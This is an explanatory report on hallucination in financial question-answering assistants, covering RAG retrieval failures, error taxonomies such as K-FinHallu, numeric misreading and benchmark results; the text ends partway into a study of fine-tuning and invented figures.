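# Hallucination in Financial Question-Answering Assistants: Wrong Numbers, Misused Terms and the Risks to Customers

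## How a financial assistant produces an answer, and what counts as a hallucination

A financial question-answering assistant is a program that answers questions about money asked in everyday language. Banks use such assistants to explain their charges, and investment firms use them to pull figures out of company accounts. Nearly all current assistants are built around a large language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and the result can be plausible but wrong. A hallucination is a statement by an AI system that contradicts its source, has no support in it, or is false. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives examples from retail finance: customers may receive false information about a product,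 a model may get the meaning of a policy term wrong, or a firm may rely on a model's output for a decision that the firm cannot properly justify.

### The systems and their users

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from three kinds of system. The first is tools that analysts use to answer questions about filings, the reports that companies must lodge with a regulator, such as the annual 10-K in the United States. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of work by blanking out numbers in the annual reports of large US companies and having the models restore them from the tables. The second is assistants that regulated financial firms offer to their customers, which normally answer from the firm's own product terms and help pages. The third is general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are open to anyone and were not built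 for financial advice.

An analyst can usually check an answer against the filing, but a customer asking about a mortgage often has no easy way to check, and the right answer depends on the details of that customer's contract. An error rate measured on filings is therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's chatbot is wrong.

UK firms are still fairly early in putting AI in front of customers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, draws on answers that the Bank and the FCA collected from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of these firms used AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that the comparison is limited because the respondents and scope differed between surveys. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which asked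 in detail about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as write text. Some 16%, which would be about 17 firms, used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to.

The 16% probably understates the share of firms whose customers read AI-written answers, because a firm may not classify a chatbot as an agent if it only looks things up and replies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a worldwide survey of firms, found that customer support was the leading front-office use of AI, at 74%. The two figures don't conflict, because that survey covered other countries and, by Mills's account, asked about pilots as well as live systems. Mills also says that newer customer chatbots interpret freer language and draw on product information, whereas earlier ones followed structured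 scripts. Those scripted chatbots could give only replies that someone at the firm had written.

According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of UK firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. So for now, a wrong answer from a firm's assistant mostly causes harm when a person reads it and acts on it.

The public has also started using general-purpose chatbots for the same questions. In a survey Mills commissioned of 5,026 UK adults, about 26% trusted these chatbots for financial advice. Among adults who had done at least one financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions.

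### From question to answer

A language model on its own is a poor source for a bank's charges, because its training text stops at some date and may never have included the bank's list of charges. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, describe RAG as the standard architecture for financial AI. Their group, at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, also had access to error data from a live service of this kind.

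An invented example will illustrate the steps. A customer took out a five-year fixed-rate mortgage in March 2024 and still owes £180,000. Borrowers who leave a fixed-rate deal early usually pay an early repayment charge. Her bank's tariff table sets this at 5% of the outstanding balance in the first year, falling by one percentage point each year to 1% in the fifth. A note under the table allows borrowers to repay up to 10% of the balance each year without charge, unless they are closing the mortgage. In December 2026 she tells the assistant about her loan and then types, "And what would it cost me to get out of it now?" She is in the third year, so the answer is 3% of £180,000, or £5,400.

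**Splitting.** Long before she asks, software splits the bank's documents into passages short enough to search and give to a model. Cho and colleagues capped theirs at 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a cut falls between the heading "Five-year fixed rates" and the table, the passage contains five percentages without the name of the product they belong to. If it falls just above the note, the 10% allowance and the exception that matters to her may end up in different passages. Old tariffs also enter the searchable collection at this stage if nobody has removed them.

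**Turning text into vectors.** An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The bank's two-year and five-year tariffs share almost all their words, so their vectors are close together, even though she needs only one of them and the other would mislead her.

**Rewriting the question.** Her message would be nearly useless as a search query, because "it" and "now" are unclear outside the conversation. A language model therefore rewrites it as a standalone question: "What is the early repayment charge on a five-year fixed-rate mortgage that began in March 2024, if the borrower repays in full in December 2026?" Cho and colleagues searched with standalone questions for the same reason. If the model takes "it" to mean a savings account she mentioned earlier, or leaves out "in full", the assistant can answer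 the wrong question even if every later step works correctly.

**Ranking.** The embedding model converts the standalone question into a vector $q$ as well, and the software scores each passage vector $p$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The highest-scoring passages go to the model that writes the answer. Cho and colleagues kept the top ten and retrieved a new ten for each question, because passages left over from earlier turns add noise. If the five-year table ranks eleventh, the model never receives it, even though the table is in the bank's documents and contains the answer.

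**Writing.** The language model now receives the conversation so far, the question and the passages. Cho and colleagues write this as

$$a_n=f(H_n,q_n,\mathcal{P}_n)$$

where $a_n$ is the answer at turn $n$, $H_n$ the earlier questions and answers, $q_n$ the current question and $\mathcal{P}_n$ the retrieved passages. Everything in $a_n$ should rest on $H_n$ and $\mathcal{P}_n$. The model can nonetheless read the wrong row, lose the word "except", add a condition that it picked up in training, or decline to answer at all. It also has a sum to do, since the figure £5,400 appears nowhere in the bank's documents.

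Before the customer sees an answer, some systems pass the draft to a detector, a model or program that checks it for hallucinations. Detectors let some wrong answers through and block some correct ones.

She can't easily tell from the answer which step failed. Suppose the assistant replies "£7,200", which is 4% of her balance. The writing model may have read the second-year row by mistake. The rewritten question may have given the loan's start date as March 2025, which would make 4% the correct reading of the table. Or the search may have returned an old tariff with different percentages. A better language model would help with the misread row but not with the old tariff. Cho and colleagues replaced live retrieval in their benchmark with a controlled set of passages so that search failures would not be mistaken for writing failures.

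### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages and the conversation so far support every claim in it. A faithful answer can still be false. Suppose the bank cut the third-year charge to 2% for all existing borrowers in October 2026, but nobody replaced the old tariff in the assistant's index. The assistant answers £5,400, which is correct under the old tariff, but the borrower would now pay £3,600. She may stay in a deal she would have left had she known the lower figure.

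A model can also give a correct answer that its passages don't support. Given the same stale tariff, it might write "2%" and be right. A regulated firm has reason to treat that lucky answer as a fault too. Mills points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct its basis.

Researchers call hallucinations intrinsic or extrinsic depending on what the output is compared with. As Zhang and colleagues use the terms, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts or misrepresents the material supplied to the model, while tests for extrinsic hallucination compare what the model produces from its internal knowledge with established facts. They hold that intrinsic hallucination matters more in finance, where information goes out of date quickly, depends on context and is often proprietary. Cho and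 colleagues also restrict their benchmark to faithfulness to the supplied passages, but they use "intrinsic" to cover claims that the passages neither support nor contradict as well.

This choice is sensible for measurement, because comparing an answer with ten passages is a bounded task, whereas comparing it with the world requires somebody who knows today's charge. But it lets some false answers through. Cho and colleagues instructed the models they tested as detectors to judge only by the conversation and the documents, and to ignore what they had learned in training. A detector that followed those instructions perfectly would accept the £5,400 figure. In the live Korean service, human assessors listed outdated reference documents under errors, as a separate item from hallucination. That makes sense for engineers, because the remedy is to maintain the document store. But the customer gets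 a wrong figure either way, so a definition that serves customers has to include false statements as well as unsupported ones.

A source can also contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test only numbers that agreed with the rest of the report. In their example, a table shows operating income of $500 million but a sentence gives it as $500 thousand, so a model that followed the table would be marked wrong even though its answer was right. They chose 10-K reports partly because regulation and careful editing make such errors less likely. A bank's help pages may not get the same scrutiny.

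A general-purpose chatbot that answers from its training alone has no retrieved passages to be faithful to, so its answers can be judged only on whether they are true.

### The K-FinHallu taxonomy

Cho and colleagues released K-FinHallu in May 2026 to test hallucination detectors. They generated correct conversations from documents of two Korean public bodies, the Financial Supervisory Service and the Korea Consumer Agency, and then planted errors in them, mostly by changing a word or a short phrase. Their classification begins with answerability, which means whether the conversation and the retrieved passages together contain enough evidence to answer the question. An answer can go wrong in four ways when the evidence is sufficient, and answering at all is an error when it is not. The examples below apply this scheme to the mortgage customer and assume the 3% tariff is current.

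| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Term misunderstanding | The assistant gives the charge as 3% of the original loan; the tariff applies it to the outstanding balance. |
| Contradictory | Number error | It gives 4%, the second-year figure. |
| Contradictory | Changed modifier | "Up to 10% a year without charge" becomes "at least 10%". |
| Contradictory | Inconsistency with earlier turns | It gave March 2029 as the end of the fixed period and now gives March 2028. |
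| Unverifiable | Fabricated detail | It adds that she must pay within 30 days, a deadline found in none of the passages. |
| Unverifiable | Subjective opinion | It adds that 3% is low for the market. |
| Irrelevance | Condition not satisfied | It quotes the charge for a two-year deal. |
| Irrelevance | Off-topic drift | Asked how much she would pay, it explains how to request a settlement. |
| Irrelevance | Question misunderstanding | Asked from when she can leave free of charge, it tells her until when she can apply for a new rate. |
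| False refusal | | It replies that it has no information on the charge, with the right table among its passages. |
| False acceptance | | The search returned only the two-year tariff, and it states a charge for her five-year deal anyway. |

When the evidence is missing and the assistant declines to answer, Cho and colleagues call it a true refusal and count it as correct. A true refusal is also called justified abstention.

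Irrelevant answers can be hard to spot because every fact in them may be accurate. One of the benchmark's questions is about the start date for monitoring preparations for a new way of valuing money market funds. The planted answer gives the date the regulation takes effect, which is on the same timeline in the source document.

A refusal can be a hallucination even though it contains no wrong figure. "I have no information on that" is a claim about the passages, which is false if they include the right table and true if they don't. False acceptance also depends on the passages. To create these cases, Cho and colleagues left a correct answer untouched and swapped its supporting passages for similar ones that lacked the evidence. The benchmark therefore labels some accurate statements of Korean financial rules as hallucinations, because the system had no grounds for them.

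The scheme describes real errors as well as planted ones, since finance experts reviewing failures of the live Korean service found all five types. It is less certain how well the terminology cases apply in other countries, because Cho and colleagues drew them from Korean regulatory language.

The benchmark also places exactly one error in each faulty conversation, but real conversations can contain several. The conversation so far counts as part of the evidence, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. If the assistant wrongly tells the customer that she is in her second year, a later answer of £7,200 agrees with that statement, while the correct answer of £5,400 would contradict it.

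## Retrieving the wrong document, year or company

A search of financial documents is likely to pick the wrong passage because the same sentences recur from year to year and from company to company. Companies usually write an annual report by revising the previous one, and US filings follow a fixed template. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yousuf, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the supply chain risks that "the company" identifies. Many filings discuss those risks in nearly identical language, so a search by meaning alone can return any of them.

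Retrieval can also confuse terms with opposite meanings. An embedding model learns what a phrase means from the words around it, so "net income" and "net loss" have similar vectors because they appear in the same tables beside the same words. The year has little effect on a passage's vector because it is a small part of the passage's meaning.

A small invented example shows how last year's passage can win. Suppose each vector had only three numbers: one for profit, one for factory closures and one for the year, positive for 2025 and negative for 2024. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and none has such a readable meaning.) An investor asks for a company's net income in 2025, which gives $q=(3,0,1)$. Last year's report states that net income was $40 million, without repeating the year, and briefly mentions a factory: $p_{2024}=(3,1,0)$. This year's report states that in 2025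 the company earned $31 million after closing two factories: $p_{2025}=(3,2,1)$. The cosine scores are

$$\cos(q,p_{2024})=\frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\sqrt{10}}=0.90,\qquad \cos(q,p_{2025})=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\sqrt{14}}\approx 0.85$$

Last year's passage ranks first because more of it is about profit. If the writing model receives only the top passage, it will probably answer $40 million, and nothing in the passage shows that the figure is a year old.

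Passages that closely resemble the correct one but differ from it in one respect are common. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, found 26,879 of them, about four per question, for the 6,251 training questions in FinQA, an older set of questions about the reports of large US companies. The period differed in 38% of these passages, the metric in 30% and the company or subsidiary in 21%. The other 11% had a mismatch of level, for example giving a figure for one business segment when the question concerned the whole company.

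### How the wrong passage gets in

Many companies have a financial year that does not match the calendar year, so an assistant can retrieve a figure for the wrong period. The Indian motorcycle maker Hero MotoCorp ends its financial year in March, so the third quarter of its fiscal 2021 ran from October to December 2020. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* includes a question about revenue in that quarter. Claude, connected to Daloopa's database, gave 8,538.85 crore rupees instead of 9,827.05 crore. That was the revenue for July to September 2021, the third quarter of the calendar year.

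Daloopa, which sells financial data, compared chatbots that search the web with a Claude model that uses its database. It asked each for 500 single figures. ChatGPT, the best of the web-searching chatbots, gave the exact expected number on 42.9% of the 170 questions about companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year. It scored 63.8% overall, which implies about 75% on the other 330 questions. The Claude model scored 92.4% on the same 170 questions. These were 2025 models, so the scores are out of date.

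Daloopa also set the rules for which year a fiscal-year label refers to, and some of the answers it marked wrong are debatable. One question asked for a "fiscal year 2022" figure for Hazama Ando, a Japanese builder. Grok gave the figure for the year ended March 2023 and called that year FY2022, as Japanese companies often do. Daloopa treated that as a fiscal 2023 figure and marked the answer wrong. The test is good evidence that fiscal years that differ from the calendar year cause trouble, but weaker evidence of how much Daloopa's product helps.

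An assistant can also take a figure for the wrong period from a quarterly filing, because a third-quarter report usually prints the three-month and nine-month figures side by side. *Show Your Work* (2026), a test built on 90 recent filings, has 36 questions on this distinction. The grading rules of *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of longer analyst tasks, give an automatic zero to work that uses the wrong filing or mixes financial and calendar years. That standard seems right to me for customers too, because a figure from the wrong year is wrong even if it is copied perfectly.

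An assistant can retrieve a document about the wrong company or brand when several match the question. A parent company and its subsidiary can both report revenue for the same year, and two brands of one banking group can both sell an "easy access saver". *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark on US filings, includes misidentified companies, people and metrics among its error types, as well as mismatched periods. Unlike an analyst's tool, a bank's assistant can restrict its search to the products a logged-in customer holds, even if she doesn't name them.

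A table row reading "Revenue 5,200 4,870" can't be interpreted if the years and the words "in millions" are in another passage. The search may miss the row because it contains neither the company nor the year, or the model may guess the missing parts. Shu and colleagues copied the column headings into every row, so that a row reads "Year: 2020 | Revenue: $5.2B". They split long tables only between rows and repeated the header in each piece. A model can still read the wrong cell in a complete table, which better retrieval won't fix.

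**A superseded tariff or rule.** In the mortgage example, the old and new tariffs share almost every word except the percentages and the date, so their vectors are nearly identical. Cosine similarity does not account for which is newer. Deleting every old tariff does not fully solve the problem, because a bank may apply a new charge only to new borrowers, and the customer from 2024 would then still need the old table. Each passage therefore needs a start date, an end date and a description of the customers it covers, and the search has to compare these with the customer's contract.

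I know of few attempts to measure this failure. *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues, 2025) uses 46 documents from the Swiss bank UBS, including product descriptions and legal policies, which are close to the material a bank's assistant would use. But its nine levels of question vary how many passages and documents an answer needs, not how old the documents are.

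**A model that rewrites follow-up questions before the search can misread them.** A customer might ask how much notice she must give to withdraw from her savings account, mention that her partner has a different one, and then type "and for that account?" If the model takes "that account" to mean hers, the search returns accurate terms for her account instead of her partner's. A check that compares the answer with the rewritten question and the retrieved passages will not detect the mistake.

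Two results give some idea of the risk, although neither comes from customers' conversations. Yousuf and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions to emphasize details such as the company and year. With one embedding model, the share of general questions for which the search found no relevant passage rose from 10% to 22%, even though the right passage appeared in the top five results more often. Shu and colleagues tested their system on conversations averaging 3.6 questions, in which later questions refer back to earlier ones. It answered 82% of individual questions correctly and got every answer right in 78% of conversations. If errors were spread at random, only about 49% of conversations would be free of them, so the errors must cluster in certain conversations. An early mistake may spoil the answers after it, or some conversations may be harder than others.

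### What happens when the system must find the page itself

FinanceBench (Islam et al., 2023) tested GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system on a sample of 150 questions about company filings, and the model answered wrongly or declined to answer 81% of the time. That model is long obsolete, and the overall score doesn't show whether a failure came from retrieving the wrong page or misreading the right one.

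Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025), in *T2-RAGBench*, made that separation possible on a large scale. They started from three older sets of questions, including FinQA, whose writers had assumed the reader already had the right page. A question such as "What was the change in revenue from 2018 to 2019?" has one answer on that page and thousands across a collection of reports. It isn't a fair test of a search because it doesn't identify the company.

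So Strich and colleagues had a language model rewrite every question to include details such as the company's name, its sector and the year of the report, while keeping the answers the same. Financial experts checked samples of both versions and judged that only 11.8% of the original questions had a single correct answer when read without the page, compared with 93% of the rewritten ones. The resulting dataset has 23,088 questions on 7,318 documents, each about a page or two long. The rewriting also introduced some errors. Strich and colleagues examined 1,583 wrong answers that models gave when supplied with the right page, and traced about 6% to a bad rewrite, which in most cases had turned a question about an amount into one about a percentage.

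They then compared several search methods, each passing three documents to the writing model. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Right document in the top three | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No documents at all | – | 5.1% |
| Vector search | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Vector and keyword search combined | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Vector search, then reranking | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| Search with an invented sample answer | 37.1% | 33.6% |
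| Search over summaries, full documents passed on | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| Right document supplied | 100% | 72.7% |

Accuracy halved when the model had to rely on vector search, and a second language model, QwQ-32B, gave almost the same results. Most of the loss comes from the search, which found the right document in 39.8% of cases. At 72.7% accuracy on those cases, the model would have answered only 29% of all questions correctly. Some correct answers must therefore have come from other documents, probably because annual reports reprint earlier years' figures.

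The scores are also slightly inflated because the scoring rule ignores plus and minus signs and errors by powers of ten. A $5 million loss reported as a $5 billion profit would count as correct, although the mistake would matter to a customer or an investor.

### Keywords, labels and reranking

The simplest remedy is to add a keyword search. The usual method, BM25, scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the question and gives rare words more weight. It can distinguish "operating expenses" from "operating income", which a vector search may confuse. A combined, or hybrid, search adds the two scores. Shu and colleagues use

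$$\text{score}(q,p)=(1-\alpha)\cos(q,p)+\alpha\,\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

with $\alpha=0.3$. On T2-RAGBench the combination raised accuracy by about five percentage points over vector search. In the comparison by Shu and colleagues it added about two. These are useful gains, but they leave most of the gap open.

Labels do more. Yousuf and colleagues took 25 annual reports from five technology companies, split them into 4,490 passages and attached details such as the company, year and section to each one. In one version they wrote the label at the start of the passage before turning it into a vector. In another they made separate vectors for the text, $t$, and the label, $m$, scaled each to length 1 and combined them:

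$$e=\frac{\alpha t+(1-\alpha)m}{\lVert \alpha t+(1-\alpha)m\rVert}$$

The second version is easier to maintain, because correcting a label doesn't require a new vector for the text. With equal weights and an OpenAI embedding model, it raised the share of general questions with a supporting passage in the top five results from 33% to 63%. For more detailed questions, writing the label into the passage worked best, raising the share from 32% to 65%. The test had only 120 questions, so small differences between the two versions mean little, but the gain over unlabelled passages is large and also appeared with a second embedding model.

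The toy example shows why this works. If a label changes the year number from 0 to −1 for last year's passage and from 1 to 2 for this year's, the scores become 0.76 and 0.84, and the correct passage ranks first.

Yousuf and colleagues' figures also show that an assistant can find the right filing but miss the passage that supports the answer. Without labels, the top five passages included at least one from the right company and year for 78% of general questions, but they included one that supported the answer for only 33%.

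A filter is stricter than a label because it removes every passage from another company or year, including near-identical ones, before the ranking starts. This works only if the system has identified the company and year correctly. Otherwise, the filter removes the right passage, and later steps can't recover it. Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, tested filters, labels and reranking on FinanceBench. They got the largest gains from labels embedded with the text, and their best design combined these with filtering by file and rewriting the question.

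On the public leaderboard for T2-RAGBench, which Strich and colleagues maintain, a system combining GPT-5.4 with a keyword search that used company and date labels reached 73.7% accuracy in May 2026. That is about what the 2025 models scored with the right document supplied. Not all of the gain comes from better search, because GPT-5.4 is a newer model. The leaderboard also scores the search separately. A search scores 1 for putting the right document first, a half for second place, a third for third place and nothing otherwise. On the FinQA questions, the average rose from 0.39 with plain vector search to 0.90.

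I'd be cautious about expecting the same from a customer assistant. A search by labels depends on the company and the year, which Strich and colleagues had put into the questions but customers often leave out.

Evidence is mixed on reranking, in which a second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages. Dadopoulos and colleagues found a powerful reranker essential for precision. In the T2-RAGBench comparison, however, a small reranker lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 30.5%, and Strich and colleagues suspect that it handled tables poorly. A firm should test a reranker on its own documents before relying on it.

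More elaborate ways of organising the documents have not clearly beaten plain vector search either. In the UBS test, plain vector search scored 0.69 out of 1 overall, a tree of summaries scored 0.71, and two designs built on graphs of linked facts scored 0.71 and 0.54. All four did badly on questions that needed quotations from at least three documents, scoring from 0.14 to 0.49. Customers ask such questions when, for example, a fee depends on a tariff, the account terms and a separate list of exemptions.

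### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can check the results of a search and search again if something is missing. Shu and colleagues describe a question about how much a company's provision for income taxes changed between 2018 and 2019. The first search found $142 million for 2019 in the income statement, but took the 2018 figure, $128 million, from a note that used a different accounting treatment. That gave a rise of 10.9%. A checking step flagged that the two figures came from different contexts, and a more specific search found $135 million for 2018 in the income statement, which made the rise 5.2%.

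On the whole FinQA test, their system answered 71.5% of questions correctly with one round of searching, 75.3% with up to two and 76.8% with up to three. A fourth round added almost nothing. The full system took about 15 seconds per question, compared with under 4 for a basic retrieval system. Repeated searching did not help with questions that drew on several tables, where the basic system made 76 errors and the full one made 77.

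These absolute scores are hard to interpret. Strich and colleagues' experts found that only about 15% of FinQA's original questions could be answered unambiguously without the page, yet Shu and colleagues report that their search put the right evidence in the top five results 82% of the time, in a collection of more than 52,000 passages. They also credit the 82% to special training of the embedding model in one part of their paper and to three rounds of searching in another. The difference between the scores for one round and three is more informative than either score alone.

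The best current evidence on agents comes from *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI. It tests models on the work of a junior analyst, with tools that include web search, a search of US company filings and a calculator. Each question is scored on several weighted checks, and a model that fails an essential check scores zero on that question. Finding a figure was no longer the hardest part of the work. In June 2026 the top scores were above 70% for summarising filings and extracting reported figures, but only in the low twenties for financial modelling and analysing past takeovers.

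Even when a question gives the company and year, it can be unclear whether it is about the whole company or its individual plans. In one published example, Vals AI asked a model whether the US health insurer Centene had owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The model's answer was that Centene owed none as a single company but did owe rebates under particular state and regulatory plans. This lost marks because the expected answer was a plain no for both years, though it might have been more useful to someone with a policy in one of those states.

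Scores have risen since. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on version 2.1 on 19 November 2026, with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.8%. The best score on version 2 in June was 57.9%, but the change of version may explain some of the rise.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to using such agents. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per question and took about three and a half minutes, while Meta's Muse Ember scored 63.8% at six cents per question and took about a minute and a half. An analyst can wait that long, but a customer in a chat window may not. If a bank limits its assistant to one quick search, the assistant can't search again when the first search goes wrong.

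## Misreading and miscalculating numbers

Even when the search returns the right table, the model still has to pick the right cells, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. A mistake in any of these steps produces a figure that looks as precise as the correct one.

### A worked example

Suppose an investor asks by what percentage a company's revenue changed in 2025, and the assistant has this invented table from the annual report:

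| € million | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,178 | 1,240 | 1,305 |
| Gross profit | 459 | 496 | 520 |

The correct calculation divides the change by the earlier year's figure:

$$\frac{1178-1240}{1240}=\frac{-62}{1240}=-5.0\%$$

Each of the following mistakes gives a different reply.

| Error | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent column | Compares 2025 with 2023 | −9.7% |
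| Adjacent row | Uses gross profit | −7.5% |
| Sign | Drops the minus | +5.0% |
| Scale | Reads millions as thousands | −5.0%, "a fall of €62,000" |
| Currency | Converts each year to dollars at that year's rate ($1.08, then $1.15 per euro) | +1.2% |
| Rounding | Rounds to 1.24 and 1.18 billion before calculating | −4.8% |
| Wrong formula | Divides by 2025 revenue | −5.3% |
| Slip in arithmetic | Subtracts and gets 72 instead of 62 | −5.8% |
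| Correct code, wrong values | Runs the right formula with the two years swapped | +5.3% |

Few readers would question −5.3% or −4.8%. The scale error doesn't show in the percentage because the division cancels it, so the investor can notice it only if the assistant also states the amount. Revenue in dollars did rise by 1.2% at those exchange rates, but the investor will take that for the company's own figure unless the assistant mentions the conversion.

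Models sometimes take a figure from the column next to the correct one. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible* (2026), a test on long financial statements, includes a company whose net assets had fallen by 4.22% from the same date a year earlier. The model answered −3.25% because it compared the latest balance, 1,311.76 million, with the 1,355.79 million in the neighbouring "beginning balance" column. Its arithmetic on those two numbers was correct.

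Changes in interest rates can also be confusing, because a change in a percentage can be correctly described in more than one way. A rate that moves from 4.25% to 4.75% rises by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). In relative terms it rises by 11.8%, since 0.5 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 0.118. If an assistant tells a customer that her rate will "rise by 0.5%", this literally means a rise to only 4.27%. On a £180,000 mortgage, she would then expect to pay about £38 more interest a year, when the actual increase is about £900.

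Small error rates also compound. The revenue question takes roughly five steps: find the row, read one year, read the other, apply the formula, and state the result with its sign and unit. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.98^5\approx 0.904$$

or about 90%. Ten such steps would bring it down to 82%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that misjudges the columns for one year is likely to misjudge them for the other too. In that case the mistakes fall together in fewer answers, and the share of correct answers is higher than the formula predicts.

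### FinQA, TAT-QA and FAITH

Two datasets from 2021 shaped how researchers test whether models read and calculate financial figures correctly. Zhiyu Chen and colleagues released FinQA, whose questions require calculations, and Fengbin Zhu and colleagues released TAT-QA, whose questions combine a table with the text around it. Both supply the relevant page, so neither tests whether a model can find it. Researchers still reuse the questions, but newer models may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues also object that such tests mainly score the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct figure reached through faulty reasoning.

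FAITH, a fill-in-the-blank test, needs no question writers because it uses sentences that companies have already published. The software takes the section of a 10-K in which managers discuss the year's results and separates the tables from the text. It then blanks out one number and its unit in a sentence, and gives the model that sentence, the sentences on either side, and all the tables with the lines that introduce them. In the worked example, the sentence might be "Revenue fell by [blank] in 2025". A hint specifies whether the answer is a percentage or an amount, because "€62 million" would fit as well as "5.0%".

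Many numbers in a report can't be worked out from its tables, so Zhang and colleagues filtered them. In a pilot on nine companies, financial experts judged that only 300 of 1,124 numbers were recoverable from the tables. Three language models then judged the same numbers. The experts agreed with 276 of the models' 287 unanimous votes that a number was recoverable, and with 626 of their 627 unanimous votes that it was not. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the models' unanimous votes to select the main set, which has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. The scoring treats "$1,230 million" and "$1.23 billion" as the same answer, and compares two figures at the precision of the less precise one.

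The test has four levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the model copies a single cell. The next level compares one metric across periods or categories, as in the revenue example. The third combines two metrics, for example to get a profit margin, and the highest needs three or more metrics or a chain of calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, including these seven:

| Model | All | Single cell (1,606) | One metric compared (635) | Two metrics (135) | Three or more, or a chain (10) |
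|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 66.7% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.9% | 73.5% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 0% |

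Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets more complex. They are probably right, but these figures only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with two metrics than with one cell, and the hardest level has ten numbers, so one answer moves a score by ten points. The decline is clearer in the pilot set, where people assigned the levels. GPT-4.1 scored 93.9% there on single cells, 87.9% on comparisons and 72.7% on pairs of metrics.

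The scores probably overstate how well the best models perform. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the main set, so it contains nothing that any of them considered unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed the hardest cases. The levels have a similar bias, because each number's level depends on which models restored it correctly. A number that no model restored correctly would therefore have no level, which may be why the four groups add up to 20 fewer than the full set.

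Scale errors were common. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right digits but wrote "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the value right 97.8% of the time but got the unit, such as a dollar or percent sign, right only 93.1% of the time.

In one of the hardest items, the model had to restore the amount a property fund paid for 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 left out the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the centre's price. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table that gave an 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million to work out a total mortgage of $39.7 million. It then subtracted the mortgage from the price and took 90% of the remainder, which gave the published figure of $20.2 million.

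But $7.2 million divided by 0.181 is $39.78 million, which rounds to $39.8 million. Without the intermediate rounding, the same method gives $20.1 million, which FAITH would have marked wrong. Gemini's reasoning was good, but its exact match depended on a rounding error. FAITH, like the older datasets, scores only the final number, so it can't detect this.

### Financial training and invented numbers

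Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that fine-tuning made one small open model, Mistral-7B, worse at handling figures, although a firm might expect it to help. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. They compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions. One was trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, such as summaries. The other was trained on similar material plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

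Each version summarised 240 passages, 80 from real 10-K filings and 160 artificial. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. Any sum of money in a summary of those passages must have been invented.

Li and Liu sorted the inventions by how hard they are to detect. An overt one has a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", so a program can find it by searching for currency symbols. A covert-explicit one is a bare quantity such as "3.3 billion", which a program has to extract and compare with the source. A covert-implicit one contains no figure but implies a measurement, such as "maintained stable debt levels", and detecting it requires some understanding of the sentence. These are the shares of summaries that their detector flagged:

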